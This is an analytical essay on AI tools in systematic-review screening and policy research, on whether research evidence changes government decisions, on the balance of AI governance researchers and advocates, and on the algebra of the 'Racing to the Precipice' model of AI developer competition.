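Newer models barely improved on older ones. On a 5% sample of the papers, eight newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, averaged 0.365 for agreement with the human reviewers, while seven older models averaged 0.347. On this scale, 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The subject of the review mattered much more. In the full test, the models together missed 18% of the relevant papers in the easiest review and 85% in the hardest.

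A careful team could probably do better than this. Some of the reviews used criteria that a model cannot check from an abstract, such as the year of publication. The original reviewers must also have made some mistakes, which count against any model that disagreed with them. Most of the newer models ran at a low reasoning setting, and OpenAI and Anthropic had replaced theirs by the time the study appeared. Huotala and colleagues also cite a 2026 study of health technology reviews by Qiu and colleagues, in which models found every relevant paper and correctly rejected 86% to 93% of the rest. Qiu's team had first adjusted its method on 1,000 abstracts from another review.

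Human screeners also miss relevant papers. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026) compared people and models on 1,131 abstracts for a review of what people infer from each other's gaze, a topic on which relevance is often a matter of interpretation. The lead reviewer screened all the abstracts, four trained students divided them up, and models from OpenAI and Google screened them seven times in March 2026. After reading the full papers, the lead reviewer judged 316 relevant.

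| Who or what screened the abstracts | Share kept for full reading | Share of relevant papers found |
|---|---|---|
| Lead reviewer, student team, and GPT-5.4 in batches of about 100 (two runs) | 42–45% | 82–83% |
| GPT-5.4, ten at a time | 44.5% | 79.7% |
| GPT-5.4, all at once | 34.6% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, in batches of about 100 | 56.7% | 83.9% |
| Gemini 3, in batches of about 100 | 63.1% | 77.2% |
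| Gemini 3, all at once | 59.0% | 66.1% |

When GPT-5.4 received the abstracts in batches, it did about as well as the people. When the researchers uploaded all the abstracts in one file, it found about 50 fewer relevant papers. It still returned a table that looked complete, so a policy researcher who did the same would have no sign that papers were missing.

Two runs of GPT-5.4 with the same files and instructions disagreed on 94 abstracts, including 29 relevant papers that only one run kept. Both runs found nearly the same share of the relevant papers, so comparing the totals would not have revealed the disagreement. A researcher can recover some of the lost papers by keeping everything that either run selects. Adding a person may help more than adding a second model, because models share much of their training data and, as Huotala and colleagues warn, probably make some of the same mistakes.

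All the shares in the table's last column may be too high. Nobody read the full text of 209 papers that both sets of people and two of the model runs had rejected, so any relevant ones among them do not count as missed. The lead reviewer also made the final decisions and may have favoured their own earlier choices. OpenAI has since released newer models than GPT-5.4.

*Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) describes two ways to divide the work. A model can screen first and a person can check its decisions, or a person can screen everything and use the model as a second reader. The first saves more time, but a person who checks only the papers the model kept will never see the ones it wrongly rejected. Having the model keep too many papers is safer, because someone will discard the extras when reading the full texts.

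Extracting data from the chosen papers can take even longer. People needed most of 2024 to do this for a review of 536 papers on COVID-19 simulations. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (2026) gives the same job to language models and measures how much their entries overlap with the human ones. Suppose a person records that a simulation includes age, household and job, while a language model records age, household and vaccination. They share two of the four distinct entries, an overlap of 50%. The overlap doesn't show which record is right. The person may have missed vaccination or the model may have added it by mistake, so someone has to check the paper.

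### Two uses in government

Avis and colleagues studied a British Foreign Office programme that answers officials' questions with rapid reviews, most of them based on six days of research. Between October 2024 and April 2025, ten researchers tried three AI tools on 19 pieces of work. They judged the tools ideal for 4, tolerable for 1, superficial for 11 and no use for 3. The tools helped most at the start, when a researcher was getting to know a topic and working out what the question meant. They helped less with judging the quality of sources or with writing. One tool favoured frequently cited papers by academics in rich countries, which is a particular problem for a programme about development.

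These are the researchers' opinions, and nobody counted errors. The researchers were also rating tools that might one day do part of their jobs, although they warmed to the tools somewhat during the pilot. For legal reasons they could not upload documents, so they could not give a tool the papers they had collected. One tool used models such as GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed. The pilot is therefore weak evidence about what such a programme could do with current tools, but its advice to design the work around a tool from the start may still hold. The researchers tried and failed to add one tool to an established method of summarising research on mpox.

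Dean Ball had a better experience while drafting the American AI Action Plan. He told Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours in September 2025 that he asked models for "a comprehensive menu of every statutory lever" available to him on an issue, meaning every power that existing law gave the government. He found models very good at this, and thought many experts were too proud to ask. He said he did not ask models to write the plan or come up with its policies.

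This was a sensible choice of task because Ball could look up each power in the law and discard any that the model had got wrong. Spotting powers that the model left out is harder, because it takes someone who already knows the law well. Ball was describing his own experience with models from 2025, and nobody appears to have checked how complete the lists were.

Ball was much less confident about asking a model to write a whole statute, and compared the result to computer code that doesn't compile. Unlike that code, which fails immediately, a badly drafted law can pass and cause trouble later. The 2022 chip rule, for example, was grammatical, but its use of "and" let Nvidia sell the A800.

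He also said young government staff all use AI for advice, often through personal accounts. One reason is that their conversations with an official tool could become public under freedom of information laws. The practice makes mistakes harder to trace, because a colleague who finds an odd clause in a draft may not know a model wrote it.

### A climate report that nobody negotiated

Even an AI tool that made no mistakes might be unsuitable for writing some reports. *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence* (Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, 2025) argues that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change needs agreement as well as a good summary of the papers. More than 700 authors worked on its last full assessment, and they reached a shared understanding across disciplines partly by arguing with one another. Because governments approve the summary, their diplomats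 rarely dispute the science in later climate talks. AI could produce the same sentences without any government having consented to them, so it could be excellent at summarising the literature "whilst fundamentally undermining" this agreement.

All four authors work on the panel's next assessment, so they know the process well and have some reason to value it. They present their scenarios as thought experiments, not predictions. In one, people come to trust AI more than experts, and groups with an agenda generate rival reports from the same papers. They also worry that two officials who ask a chatbot about melting permafrost could get slightly different answers. An official chatbot that quoted the report word for word would reduce that problem.

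They don't want a ban. They cite a survey in which scientists who are not native English speakers needed 91% more time to read papers in English, so a ban on AI translation would make it harder for many of them to take part.

One argument for more automation is that it could make living reviews affordable. In the software engineering test, DeepSeek V4 Pro screened an average of about 1,400 papers per review for about $12. A person who spent 89 seconds on each paper would need about 36 hours. If a subject produced that many new papers every month, screening them for a year would cost about $145 with the model or take a person about 430 hours. A monthly search could have found the laboratory trial that the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* narrowly missed. Buck and colleagues accept that by 2030 it might look inevitable that scientists will keep what they know in "living evidence databases".

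Using AI to screen papers removes only part of the work of updating a literature review. A tool that misses half the relevant papers will miss many of the same ones when rerun. Someone must also decide whether each new paper changes the conclusion, and in a disputed field that can take longer than finding the paper.

The climate panel could use AI tools to keep its evidence current and still have people negotiate a summary every few years. Automation poses less risk to the AI safety report, because governments do not approve it line by line. But the report's authority comes from the experts who back it, so they would still have to read and debate anything a model drafted.

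### What the user still has to know

AI research tools reduce the technical knowledge people need to follow a discussion, because explanations are now very easy to get. A policy researcher who has never heard of memory bandwidth can ask a model what it is, request an example and keep asking until it makes sense. The policymaker who reportedly changed position after learning the price of fine-tuning could now look it up in a minute.

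But models also make mistakes that look right to someone who has not read the original. A summary could repeat the mistaken statement about link speed in the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2023 chip rule and cite the correct page, or present the laboratory trial's estimate for one task as its estimate for all three core tasks. A model that reads only published papers would also miss what specialists say to one another, such as the physicists' doubts about Weber.

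Better models would not necessarily remove the need for a capable user. Some people ignore correct answers or ask the wrong questions, as some of the novices in Zhang's study presumably did.

The minimum technical knowledge a researcher needs to sign a briefing stays about the same or rises slightly, because the researcher now has to check a machine's work as well. These checks mostly require statistics. Suppose a tool rejects 10,000 papers, and a researcher spends about a day reading 300 of the rejected abstracts, chosen at random. If none is relevant, up to about 1% of the rejected papers, or 100 papers, could still be relevant at the usual 95% confidence level. If the tool kept 200 relevant papers, it might have missed as much as a third of the evidence. A researcher who doesn't know how to do this calculation could easily conclude from the sample that the tool missed nothing.

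### Whether agents can do the research

Original research, unlike a literature review, often doesn't follow known steps. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the main questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. An agent is a model that works through a long task on its own, using tools such as a web browser and rented computers. These agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and each had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and a separate budget for chips. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

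The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired servers that kept crashing, although most of the collaborators Kirgis's team surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck. The authors nonetheless rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent had planned to explore different approaches for 42 hours but settled on one after 5. When other AI systems criticised the experiments' design, the agents mostly added caveats and carried on.

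The researchers who wrote the original papers were impressed by the agents' literature reviews, but the agents' finished papers cited far fewer works than the originals, 36 against 69 in one case and 16 against 52 in the other. The AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts considered most serious, but listed them among many minor ones, and the agents treated all the objections as about equally important. A distiller with room for only two caveats in a minister's briefing needs to be good at judging which objections matter most.

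Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading AI-written work. They may also have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw almost all the same failures, so the result probably isn't due to a weakness of one model. They planned to test Opus 5 and Fable 5 next, and those models might do better.

For formal modelling, such as the mathematics of AI races, the experiment suggests that software will take over the calculations before the judgement. Once someone has written down the assumptions, others can check a solution for the equilibrium, and agents have already beaten experts at some tasks with a clear measure of success. It is much harder to check whether the assumptions describe real AI companies. AI models can probably help with that too, since the agents in the experiment proposed hypotheses similar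 to the researchers' own. However, the agents were much worse at recognising that an approach had failed and starting again.

A modeller with good tools could try fifty versions of a race model in an afternoon and see which conclusions hold in all of them. Skill at algebra would then matter less. The modeller would still need to know enough game theory to notice when a result depends on an odd assumption, and enough about AI companies to tell which assumptions are odd.

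## Whether better evidence changes policy

Officials who receive a good synthesis may not read it, may not believe it, or may accept it and carry on as before. Researchers have tested each possibility on real officials. Only one of the four sets of experiments described here concerns AI, and it measured whether American state legislators responded to an email. The others concern preschools, tax letters and city notices, so they apply to AI only by analogy.

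### Brazilian mayors and a tax letter

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with Brazilian local governments, whose mayors have wide powers over schools, health and local taxes. In the first, 764 officials from 579 municipalities, about half of them mayors, were surveyed at conferences in 2017 and 2018. Each estimated how much a preschool programme would improve children's test scores in their own municipality. They were then offered the result of a real study, knowing only where it took place and how many children took part. To see the result, they had to give up some of their 100 lottery tickets for a trip to the United States. On average they offered tickets worth about $36.

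Officials who saw a result moved their estimates about a third of the way towards it, though roughly a quarter of them did not move at all. They gave larger studies more weight, but much less than the difference in size justified. A Colombian study with 1,420 participants was 10.9 times as large as a Jamaican one with 130. Suppose an official gives the Jamaican result 20% of the weight and their prior opinion 80%, a ratio of 1 to 4. Under simple assumptions, the ratio should be 10.9 times higher for the Colombian study, which would give that study 73% of the weight. The officials' ratio was only 1.8 times higher, which in this example gives it 31%.

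Policy professionals made a similar mistake in an experiment by Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville, which Hjort and colleagues use as a comparison. They gave too little weight to the width of a study's confidence interval. They also responded more strongly to good news about a policy than to bad. Suppose someone expects a programme to raise scores by 10 points, then reads one study that found 14 and another that found 6. If they move halfway towards good news but only a quarter of the way towards bad news, their estimate rises to 12 and then falls only to 10.5, even though the two studies cancel out. Hjort and colleagues looked for this optimism among the Brazilian officials and did not find it, so it may depend on the people or the topic. Participants in both experiments neglected uncertainty. A minister who did the same would treat the biology trial's estimate of 1.42 as nearly certain, which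 is another reason to leave it out of a short briefing.

The second Brazilian experiment measured what governments did. In late 2016, 1,818 mayors were due at a convention for new and re-elected mayors. Hjort's team invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on raising local tax revenue. A Brazilian instructor summarised six studies of reminder letters to taxpayers, showed a sample letter and handed out a short printed brief. About 38% of the invited mayors came. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities and asked whether they sent reminders.

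About 32% of the uninvited municipalities did, and the researchers estimate that attending the session raised the figure by 10.3 percentage points. To get this estimate, they in effect took the difference between all the invited mayors and all the uninvited ones, roughly 4 points, and divided it by the share who attended. Comparing attendees with everyone else would be misleading, because mayors who choose to attend a session on tax may be keener on tax reform anyway. The estimate has a standard error of 5.3 points, so its 95% interval runs from about zero to 21.

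This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from an easy case. Reminder letters are cheap, bring in money and offend hardly anyone, and the mayors heard about them from an organisation they trusted. Hjort and colleagues concede that a recommendation without any research behind it might have worked just as well.

### Successful trials that cities did not use

DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2023) point out in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* that Vivalt and Coville's participants mostly considered hypothetical decisions. Their own study followed up 73 randomised trials in 30 American cities. Between 2015 and 2019, city departments had worked with the Behavioral Insights Team, a consultancy that began inside the British government, to test small changes to letters and emails, such as simpler wording in a demand for an unpaid traffic fine. In 2021 the researchers asked each department whether it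 had used any of the tested versions since, and in 27% of cases it had.

They also asked 118 experts to predict the answers. DellaVigna, Kim and colleagues (2024), in a later summary with the same title, set the predictions beside the results:

| Type of trial | Adoption that experts predicted | Actual adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Zero or negative effect | 11% | 25% (4 of 16) |
| Positive but not statistically significant | 23% | 25% (6 of 24) |
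| Positive and statistically significant | 47% | 30% (10 of 33) |
| New letter or email | 30% | 12% (6 of 52) |
| Change to an existing letter or email | 41% | 67% (14 of 21) |

Cities kept 30% of the ideas that had clearly worked and 25% of the rest, but 73 trials are too few to show that evidence makes no difference. The 95% interval for the gap runs from about 15 points in favor of the rest to 26 points in favor of the clear successes. The experts' predictions imply a gap of about 29 points, so they were probably too optimistic, but evidence could still have a moderate influence.

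The difference between new and existing letters is too large to be chance. Departments that already sent a letter every year kept using the new wording, but if the trial had created the letter, the city usually never sent it again. Cost does not seem to explain this, because the gap was nearly the same for emails, which cost almost nothing to send. The gap also appeared among trials within the same city. But trials of new and existing letters may have differed in other ways, because nobody assigned them at random.

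Lack of knowledge also does not explain why the cities dropped successful ideas. City staff had helped design the trials, and 14 of the 15 whose memories the researchers could check recalled the results correctly. The researchers asked staff why their cities had dropped successful ideas, and received answers about 25 trials. Staff said it would help most if their leaders made adoption a priority. They ranked this above stronger evidence, and put money near the bottom. The researchers estimate that the cities achieved only a third of the improvement they would have made by adopting every idea that worked.

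DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed the Brazilian data and found that the briefing was also more persuasive in municipalities that already wrote to taxpayers. This suggests that, in AI governance, a finding is more likely to be adopted if it changes one question in a report companies already file than if it requires a new agency. The comparison is limited because AI rules can face industry lobbying, which changes such as a clearer traffic fine do not.

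### Emails about AI to 7,300 offices

The one experiment on AI policy tested how to get legislators' attention. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 American state legislative offices. Some emails contained a story about AI, others gave expert information, and a control group got only a description of the think tank. The emails also presented AI as either a matter of technological competition or an ethical issue. They counted link clicks, webinar registrations and webinar attendance.

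Compared with the control emails, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%. The researchers treat the two as equally effective. Ethical framing also did as well as economic framing. These percentages are relative, so if 5 offices in 100 would have responded to the control email, expert information would bring that to 6.4 and a story to 6.7. A click is also weak evidence of how a legislator will vote.

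The experiment took place in late 2021, about a year before ChatGPT came out, when many legislators knew little about AI and had not taken sides (Schiff and Schiff, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*). Schiff has since surveyed 129 state legislators to study whether AI policy, which looked bipartisan at first, is dividing along party lines (*How New Issues Become Polarized*). If it is, legislators may now care more about who sent an email than about whether it contains a story.

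An experiment could get much closer to actual decisions. In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, the political scientist Adam Zelizer describes briefing about 75 legislators in a Southern state on real bills. He prepared briefings on 16 bills and chose four at random for each legislator, so he could compare their positions on the bills he had explained with their positions on the others. A group that already briefs legislators on AI could do the same at little extra cost, if it was willing to leave some bills unexplained.

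### Three researchers for every advocate

Two people who lobby governments about AI go further, arguing that the field already produces more research than it can use. One is Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Washington advocacy group Center for AI Policy. In 2025 he estimated that the United States had 202.5 full-time-equivalent AI governance researchers and 55.75 advocates, or 3.6 researchers per advocate.

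He classified people by the job titles on organisations' websites and LinkedIn profiles. He counted a "fellow" or "policy analyst" as a researcher and a "communications director" as an advocate. He divided managers and support staff between the two groups according to what their organisation did. He left out government employees, most professors, people working on technical alignment, and the ten staff of his own organisation. He made many of these decisions quickly. He did not publish the list, partly because some groups avoid being publicly associated with catastrophic risk, so anyone who wants to check the count would have to redo it.

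He thinks the ratio should be reversed because research helps only by making advocates more effective. Suppose a surveyor makes every builder 1% more productive. With 1,000 builders, the surveyor adds as much as ten more builders would. With two builders, the surveyor adds only a fiftieth of a builder's work and would contribute more by building. By the same reasoning, if there are 55.75 advocates, another researcher is worth more than another advocate only if the researcher makes every advocate at least 1.8% more effective.

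Each further step between a piece of work and an actual decision weakens its effect, so Green-Lowe sorts the field by distance from the decision:

| Steps removed | Kind of work |
|---|---|
| 0 | Passing, enforcing or interpreting rules |
| 1 | Persuading the people who do that |
| 2 | Drafting bills, polling, surveying existing laws |
| 3 | Commenting on proposals, such as where to set a compute threshold |
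| 4 | Theory, forecasts and overviews |

He would like most people to work one step away, with perhaps 10% or 20% drafting.

Many researchers also talk to officials, but he argues that researchers still outnumber advocates when this work is counted. Suppose that 200 researchers each spend a tenth of their time on advocacy and are half as effective per hour as professionals, because they have less practice and fewer contacts. Their advocacy takes as much time as 20 full-time jobs but achieves as much as 10 professionals would. Moving those hours out of the research total leaves about 180 researchers and 65 advocates, a ratio of nearly three to one. He suggests that researchers who believe they influence policy ask themselves which officials they spoke to that month and what those officials will now do differently.

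His best evidence comes from his own meetings. In December 2024, at least five congressional offices were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. In April 2025, the director of a congressman's district office asked him for material to help explain what a data centre is. Answering such questions takes no new research and little technical knowledge, which supports the claim that most policy work needs only a modest amount of technical knowledge.

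Green-Lowe's arithmetic is less convincing because it assumes that only advocates use research. Government employees also use it when they draft and enforce rules. If 500 officials used a researcher's work in addition to the advocates, the researcher would need to make each of them only about 0.2% more effective to be worth as much as another advocate. A paper can also be useful for years, although many have hardly any readers. Green-Lowe had a stake in the argument, too. Most of the institutional donors who fund AI safety had turned down his organisation, and he thought it very likely that all its staff would soon need new jobs.

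### Policymakers who have not had the conversation

In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2026) makes a similar argument from experience in Europe and at international bodies. He runs CeSIA, a French think tank that does the kind of advocacy he recommends, and he tells readers to discount his view for that reason.

He says companies and governments ignore safety measures that everyone in the field already knows about. When SaferAI, a nonprofit, rated AI companies on how they manage risk, the best scored 35%. Checking orders for synthetic DNA, so that nobody can buy the parts of a dangerous virus, is an old and fairly cheap idea that even the American AI Action Plan mentioned, but it is still not mandatory. He thinks the main reason is that most of the 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic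 risk from AI. He places policymakers on a scale:

- **Level 0:** knows that serious people think there is a big problem.
- **Level 1:** is convinced that AI could threaten humanity's existence.
- **Level 2:** actively works to reduce that risk.
- **Level 3:** does so even alone or at some political cost.

Segerie estimates that at least a third of the policymakers he has met at international forums have not reached Level 0. By mid-2026, 40 members of the US Congress, about 7%, had publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental work). That number was doubling roughly every five and a half months, so any briefing that quotes it should include the date. Segerie puts about three of these members at Level 3.

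Segerie also searched 1,534 written submissions to the United Nations' dialogue on AI governance for particular words. "Cyber" appeared in 518, "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one, while 32 discussed biological risks. A reader objected that a submission can discuss AI takeover without using the word, so he or she had an AI model check every submission and found 108, or 7%, that raised loss of control or something similar. Segerie then used another model to reread the 64 submissions that his software had tagged as discussing AI that pursues its own goals. He found about nine that explicitly mentioned extinction, human disempowerment or uncontrollable superintelligence.

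A distiller could therefore report one, nine or 108 submissions, depending on the question. The counts support the claim that few organisations write about human extinction, but not the claim that almost none worry about losing control of AI. They also don't show why an organisation left the subject out. Some may never have thought about it, and others may have considered the danger and rejected it. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, left the 2026 AI summit in Delhi with the impression that policymakers in many countries had heard of artificial general intelligence and dismissed it as an American imperialist idea. More conversations with the same sort of people might not change that, and Segerie agrees that advocates independent of American companies would be more persuasive.

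Segerie expects almost nothing from a single 30-minute meeting with a minister's chief of staff. He cites research in which ten-minute doorstep conversations, one of the best methods of persuasion known, changed attitudes by only 0.08 standard deviations. He concludes that officials need to hear the same message repeatedly from different people. Yet one 45-minute session for mayors in Brazil seems to have changed what some municipalities did more than a year later. The mayors left with a sample letter and a cheap way to raise money, which is much easier to act on than a new belief about the future of humanity. An advocate with only one meeting would probably do better to bring a specific request.

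### What advocates would ask for

Even if advocates won officials' attention, they would still need measures worth proposing. One reader of Segerie's essay doubted that existing safety measures are good enough, and another pointed out that AI systems that keep learning after release could make many current tests useless. Segerie accepts that nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system, but replies that cheap measures such as incident reports and outside testing would reduce nearer risks and show when current methods begin to fail. This is a good argument for adopting these measures now, but doing so would make research more important later, because someone has to interpret the reports and design the next set of tests.

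SaferAI's ratings fit either view. A company that combined the best practices of all its competitors would still score only 59%. The missing 41% could reflect measures that companies lack the will to adopt or that nobody has worked out how to put into practice.

Proposals also fail because of their details, even when governments are determined to act, as the loopholes in the American chip controls showed. The thresholds in those controls limited which chips Nvidia could sell, although Green-Lowe places arguments about where to set a threshold three steps from any real effect. The loophole for chips rented over the internet fits his view better, because officials had understood it for years but lacked a law to close it.

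Green-Lowe would answer that whether a bill passes depends much more on the news and the strength of its coalition than on its quality. He therefore prefers many reasonable attempts to one perfect one, and thinks almost any rule would be better than none. That may be true of rules that are easy to correct. The Commerce Department replaced its faulty chip rule after a year because it could rewrite its own regulations. Congress is much slower, and a flawed statute might stay in force for a decade.

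Ball mainly worries that hasty regulation will lock in bad rules. Segerie thinks they disagree mostly because Segerie considers catastrophe much more likely, and that if the chance of an AI takeover is about even, doing nothing is far more dangerous than adopting an imperfect law. But a high risk also makes choosing the wrong law more harmful. Suppose the risk is 50%, a hasty law would reduce it to 45%, and a better law two years later would reduce it to 35%. Passing the hasty law lowers the risk by 5 points if no other law would have passed, but leaves it 10 points higher if it prevents the better one. The decision depends on how likely the better law is and whether it would come in time, which neither man can know.

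Raising awareness without concrete proposals can also backfire, according to the AI researcher Richard Ngo. He gives the example of people who were worried about AI and founded new companies to build it, including OpenAI. Segerie partly agrees, but says advocates now have plenty of specific requests, such as firm enforcement of the European code for developers of general-purpose models.

Advocates' figures need checking too. To show what political will could achieve, Segerie quoted a guess by Ryan Greenblatt, of the nonprofit Redwood Research, that a strong international agreement would cut the risk of AI takeover from about 45% to 7%. Greenblatt replied under the essay that he now expected a much smaller reduction, and Segerie added a note giving the newer figure as about 19%. Both figures are one researcher's judgement, but an advocate who had already quoted the first to a minister would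 have greatly overstated the benefit of an agreement.

### Which side of the ratio distillers are on

Green-Lowe counts most distillers as researchers because they tend to have titles such as "fellow" or "policy analyst", but his table places their work at varying distances from a decision. A survey of what state legislatures are doing about AI is two steps away, since an advocate can use it in a meeting that week. An overview that organises research for other researchers is four steps away. Both are literature syntheses, and they differ mainly in who reads them. Someone who explains to an official in person what a data centre is may use the same knowledge one step from a decision.

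The ratio depends heavily on how people are classified. If 40 of his 202.5 researchers spend their time answering officials' questions, counting them as advocates instead leaves 162.5 researchers and 95.75 advocates, or 1.7 to one. Nobody seems to have counted how many researchers do this work.

The Brazilian session is the best evidence that a distiller's work can change policy. The instructor summarised other people's studies without jargon or regression tables, gave the size of the effects, and explained which features of a letter made it work. Delivering the summary in person also seems to have mattered. The team later emailed the same brief to mayors who were invited but did not attend, and Hjort and colleagues report that few of them clicked on the link. A distiller who only publishes a summary will probably get few readers too.

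Distillers differ from advocates, who start with a policy and look for evidence that supports it. Officials rely on distillers to report the evidence against a policy too. The *International AI Safety Report* recommends no policies partly for this reason. Segerie admits that his group gets into some technical and diplomatic meetings because people there do not see it as an advocacy organisation.

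Advocates and distillers also have different rules about what they may leave out. About ten civil society groups, most of which had publicly called for international limits on dangerous AI, drafted a joint submission to an international consultation. It named no risks, because the groups feared that officials who disagreed about one would ignore the whole letter. Segerie hesitated for two weeks, then refused to sign and sent a separate submission that named the risks. The other groups' choice was defensible for advocates trying to get a first meeting. A distiller who left out the main risk for the same reason would mislead readers, who would have no way of knowing it was missing.

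After the meeting, somebody still has to make sure the finding becomes part of an office's routine. The American cities dropped most of the new letters that worked, even though their staff knew the results. A distiller who phones an official six months later to ask what happened may achieve more than one who has started the next review. Funders can't tell from job titles who does this follow-up, so when deciding whether to pay for another researcher or another advocate, they should ask how much of the job consists of talking to officials.

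## How a race between AI developers is modelled

Two well-known race models use formulas to show how much safety competing AI developers would give up, whether they would behave better if they knew more about each other's progress, and how risky the technology must be before regulation does more good than harm. These questions are much harder to answer in prose than the general question of why competition tempts developers to neglect safety. A patient reader can check the main results with school algebra.

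### Capability, safety and enmity

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI system. The rules are simple:

1. Each team has a capability, c, which it cannot change. It chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
2. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score wins.
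3. The winner's system works with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster that hits every team equally.
4. A winner whose system works gets 1, and everyone gets 0 in a disaster. If a rival wins and its system works, each loser gets 1 − e.

Enmity, written e, measures how much a team minds losing. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) explain in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that a team with e = 0.4 regards a rival's victory as 40% as bad as a disaster. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's safe success just as bad as a disaster.

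If the winner chooses safety s, its expected payoff is s, and each loser's is (1 − e)s. Losers therefore also benefit from the winner's precautions, unless enmity, e, is at its maximum of 1.

### How much safety the leader can afford

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can still win by choosing a level just below s − d. The laggard then compares two payoffs:

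- If it undercuts the leader and wins, it gets about s − d.
- If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s.

The laggard has no reason to undercut once these are equal:

s − d = (1 − e)s

es = d

s = d/e

If the leader took more precautions than this, the laggard would undercut it by taking fewer. If the leader took fewer than this, it would add risk for no benefit. When d/e is more than 1, the leader can choose complete safety and still win.

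With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so there is a 60% chance of disaster. The laggard could win with a safety level just under 0.2, which would be worth about 0.2. Losing is also worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the laggard stays behind. With enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%.

| Leader's advantage (d) | Disaster if e = 0.25 | Disaster if e = 0.5 | Disaster if e = 1 |
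|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

A prose argument would lead us to expect that less enmity and a bigger lead both improve safety. The formula also shows that halving enmity improves safety exactly as much as doubling the lead, until the leader reaches complete safety.

Both teams would prefer to be more careful. When d = 0.2 and e = 0.5, if both took full precautions, the leader would win and get 1 instead of 0.4, and the laggard would get 0.5 instead of 0.2. But the laggard could then reduce its safety to just under 0.8, win the race and get nearly 0.8. The leader would respond by reducing its own safety slightly, and the two would keep making cuts until the laggard had nothing more to gain. Self-interest would not stop the teams from making these cuts, but an enforceable agreement could.

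A game theorist who checked this derivation would notice that the model has other equilibria, which the algebra does not show. An equilibrium is a pair of choices where neither team gains by changing only its own. Suppose the laggard takes no precautions and the leader chooses 0.2. Their scores are then equal, and the model has to give ties to the leader. If the leader took more precautions, it would lose to a team that was certain to cause a disaster. The laggard cannot win whatever it does. Neither team gains by changing its choice, yet the chance of disaster is 80% instead of 60%.

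Armstrong and colleagues report only the safest of these equilibria. This is reasonable, because a trailing developer that chose to take no precautions would regret that choice if it did win. But the 60% is not the only possible outcome.

### What the teams know about each other

Real teams rarely know exactly how far ahead or behind they are. To model this uncertainty, Armstrong and colleagues give each team a random capability, with every value between 0 and a maximum, μ, equally likely. If μ is large, differences in capability are large compared with anything a team can gain by neglecting safety. The researchers then solve the model under three conditions.

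**Nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own.** This is plausible because, as the paper points out, AI researchers at the time knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Since the teams are equally ignorant, they all choose the same s, and each of the n teams wins with probability 1/n.

Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − (1 − e)s, or es, so the team gains esε/μ. But it would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those cases it has only made a disaster more likely, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

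s = μ/(en)

With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each chooses 0.5, and there is a 50% chance of disaster.

When each team knows only its own capability, stronger teams can be more careful. With two teams, each chooses a safety level of s = c/(1 + e), where c is its capability and e is the enmity between the teams. For example, a team with a capability of 0.6 and enmity of 0.5 chooses s = 0.4.

**Every team knows every team's capability.** The leader chooses s = d/e, as before, and the overall chance of disaster is an average over all possible leads. With two teams and μ = 1, the average lead is a third. If e = 1, average safety is also a third, so the chance of disaster is 67%.

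Putting other numbers into the paper's formulas gives the following chances of disaster:

| Teams | μ | e | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 2 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
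| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is the safest condition in every row. An ignorant team might already be winning, in which case neglecting safety only adds danger. A team that knows it is behind, however, will lose unless it takes a risk. The leader knows this and has to take risks too. Races with a large lead do not offset the danger of close ones, because a leader can be no more than completely safe. With two teams, μ = 2 and e = 1, the lead is too small for complete safety three times out of four.

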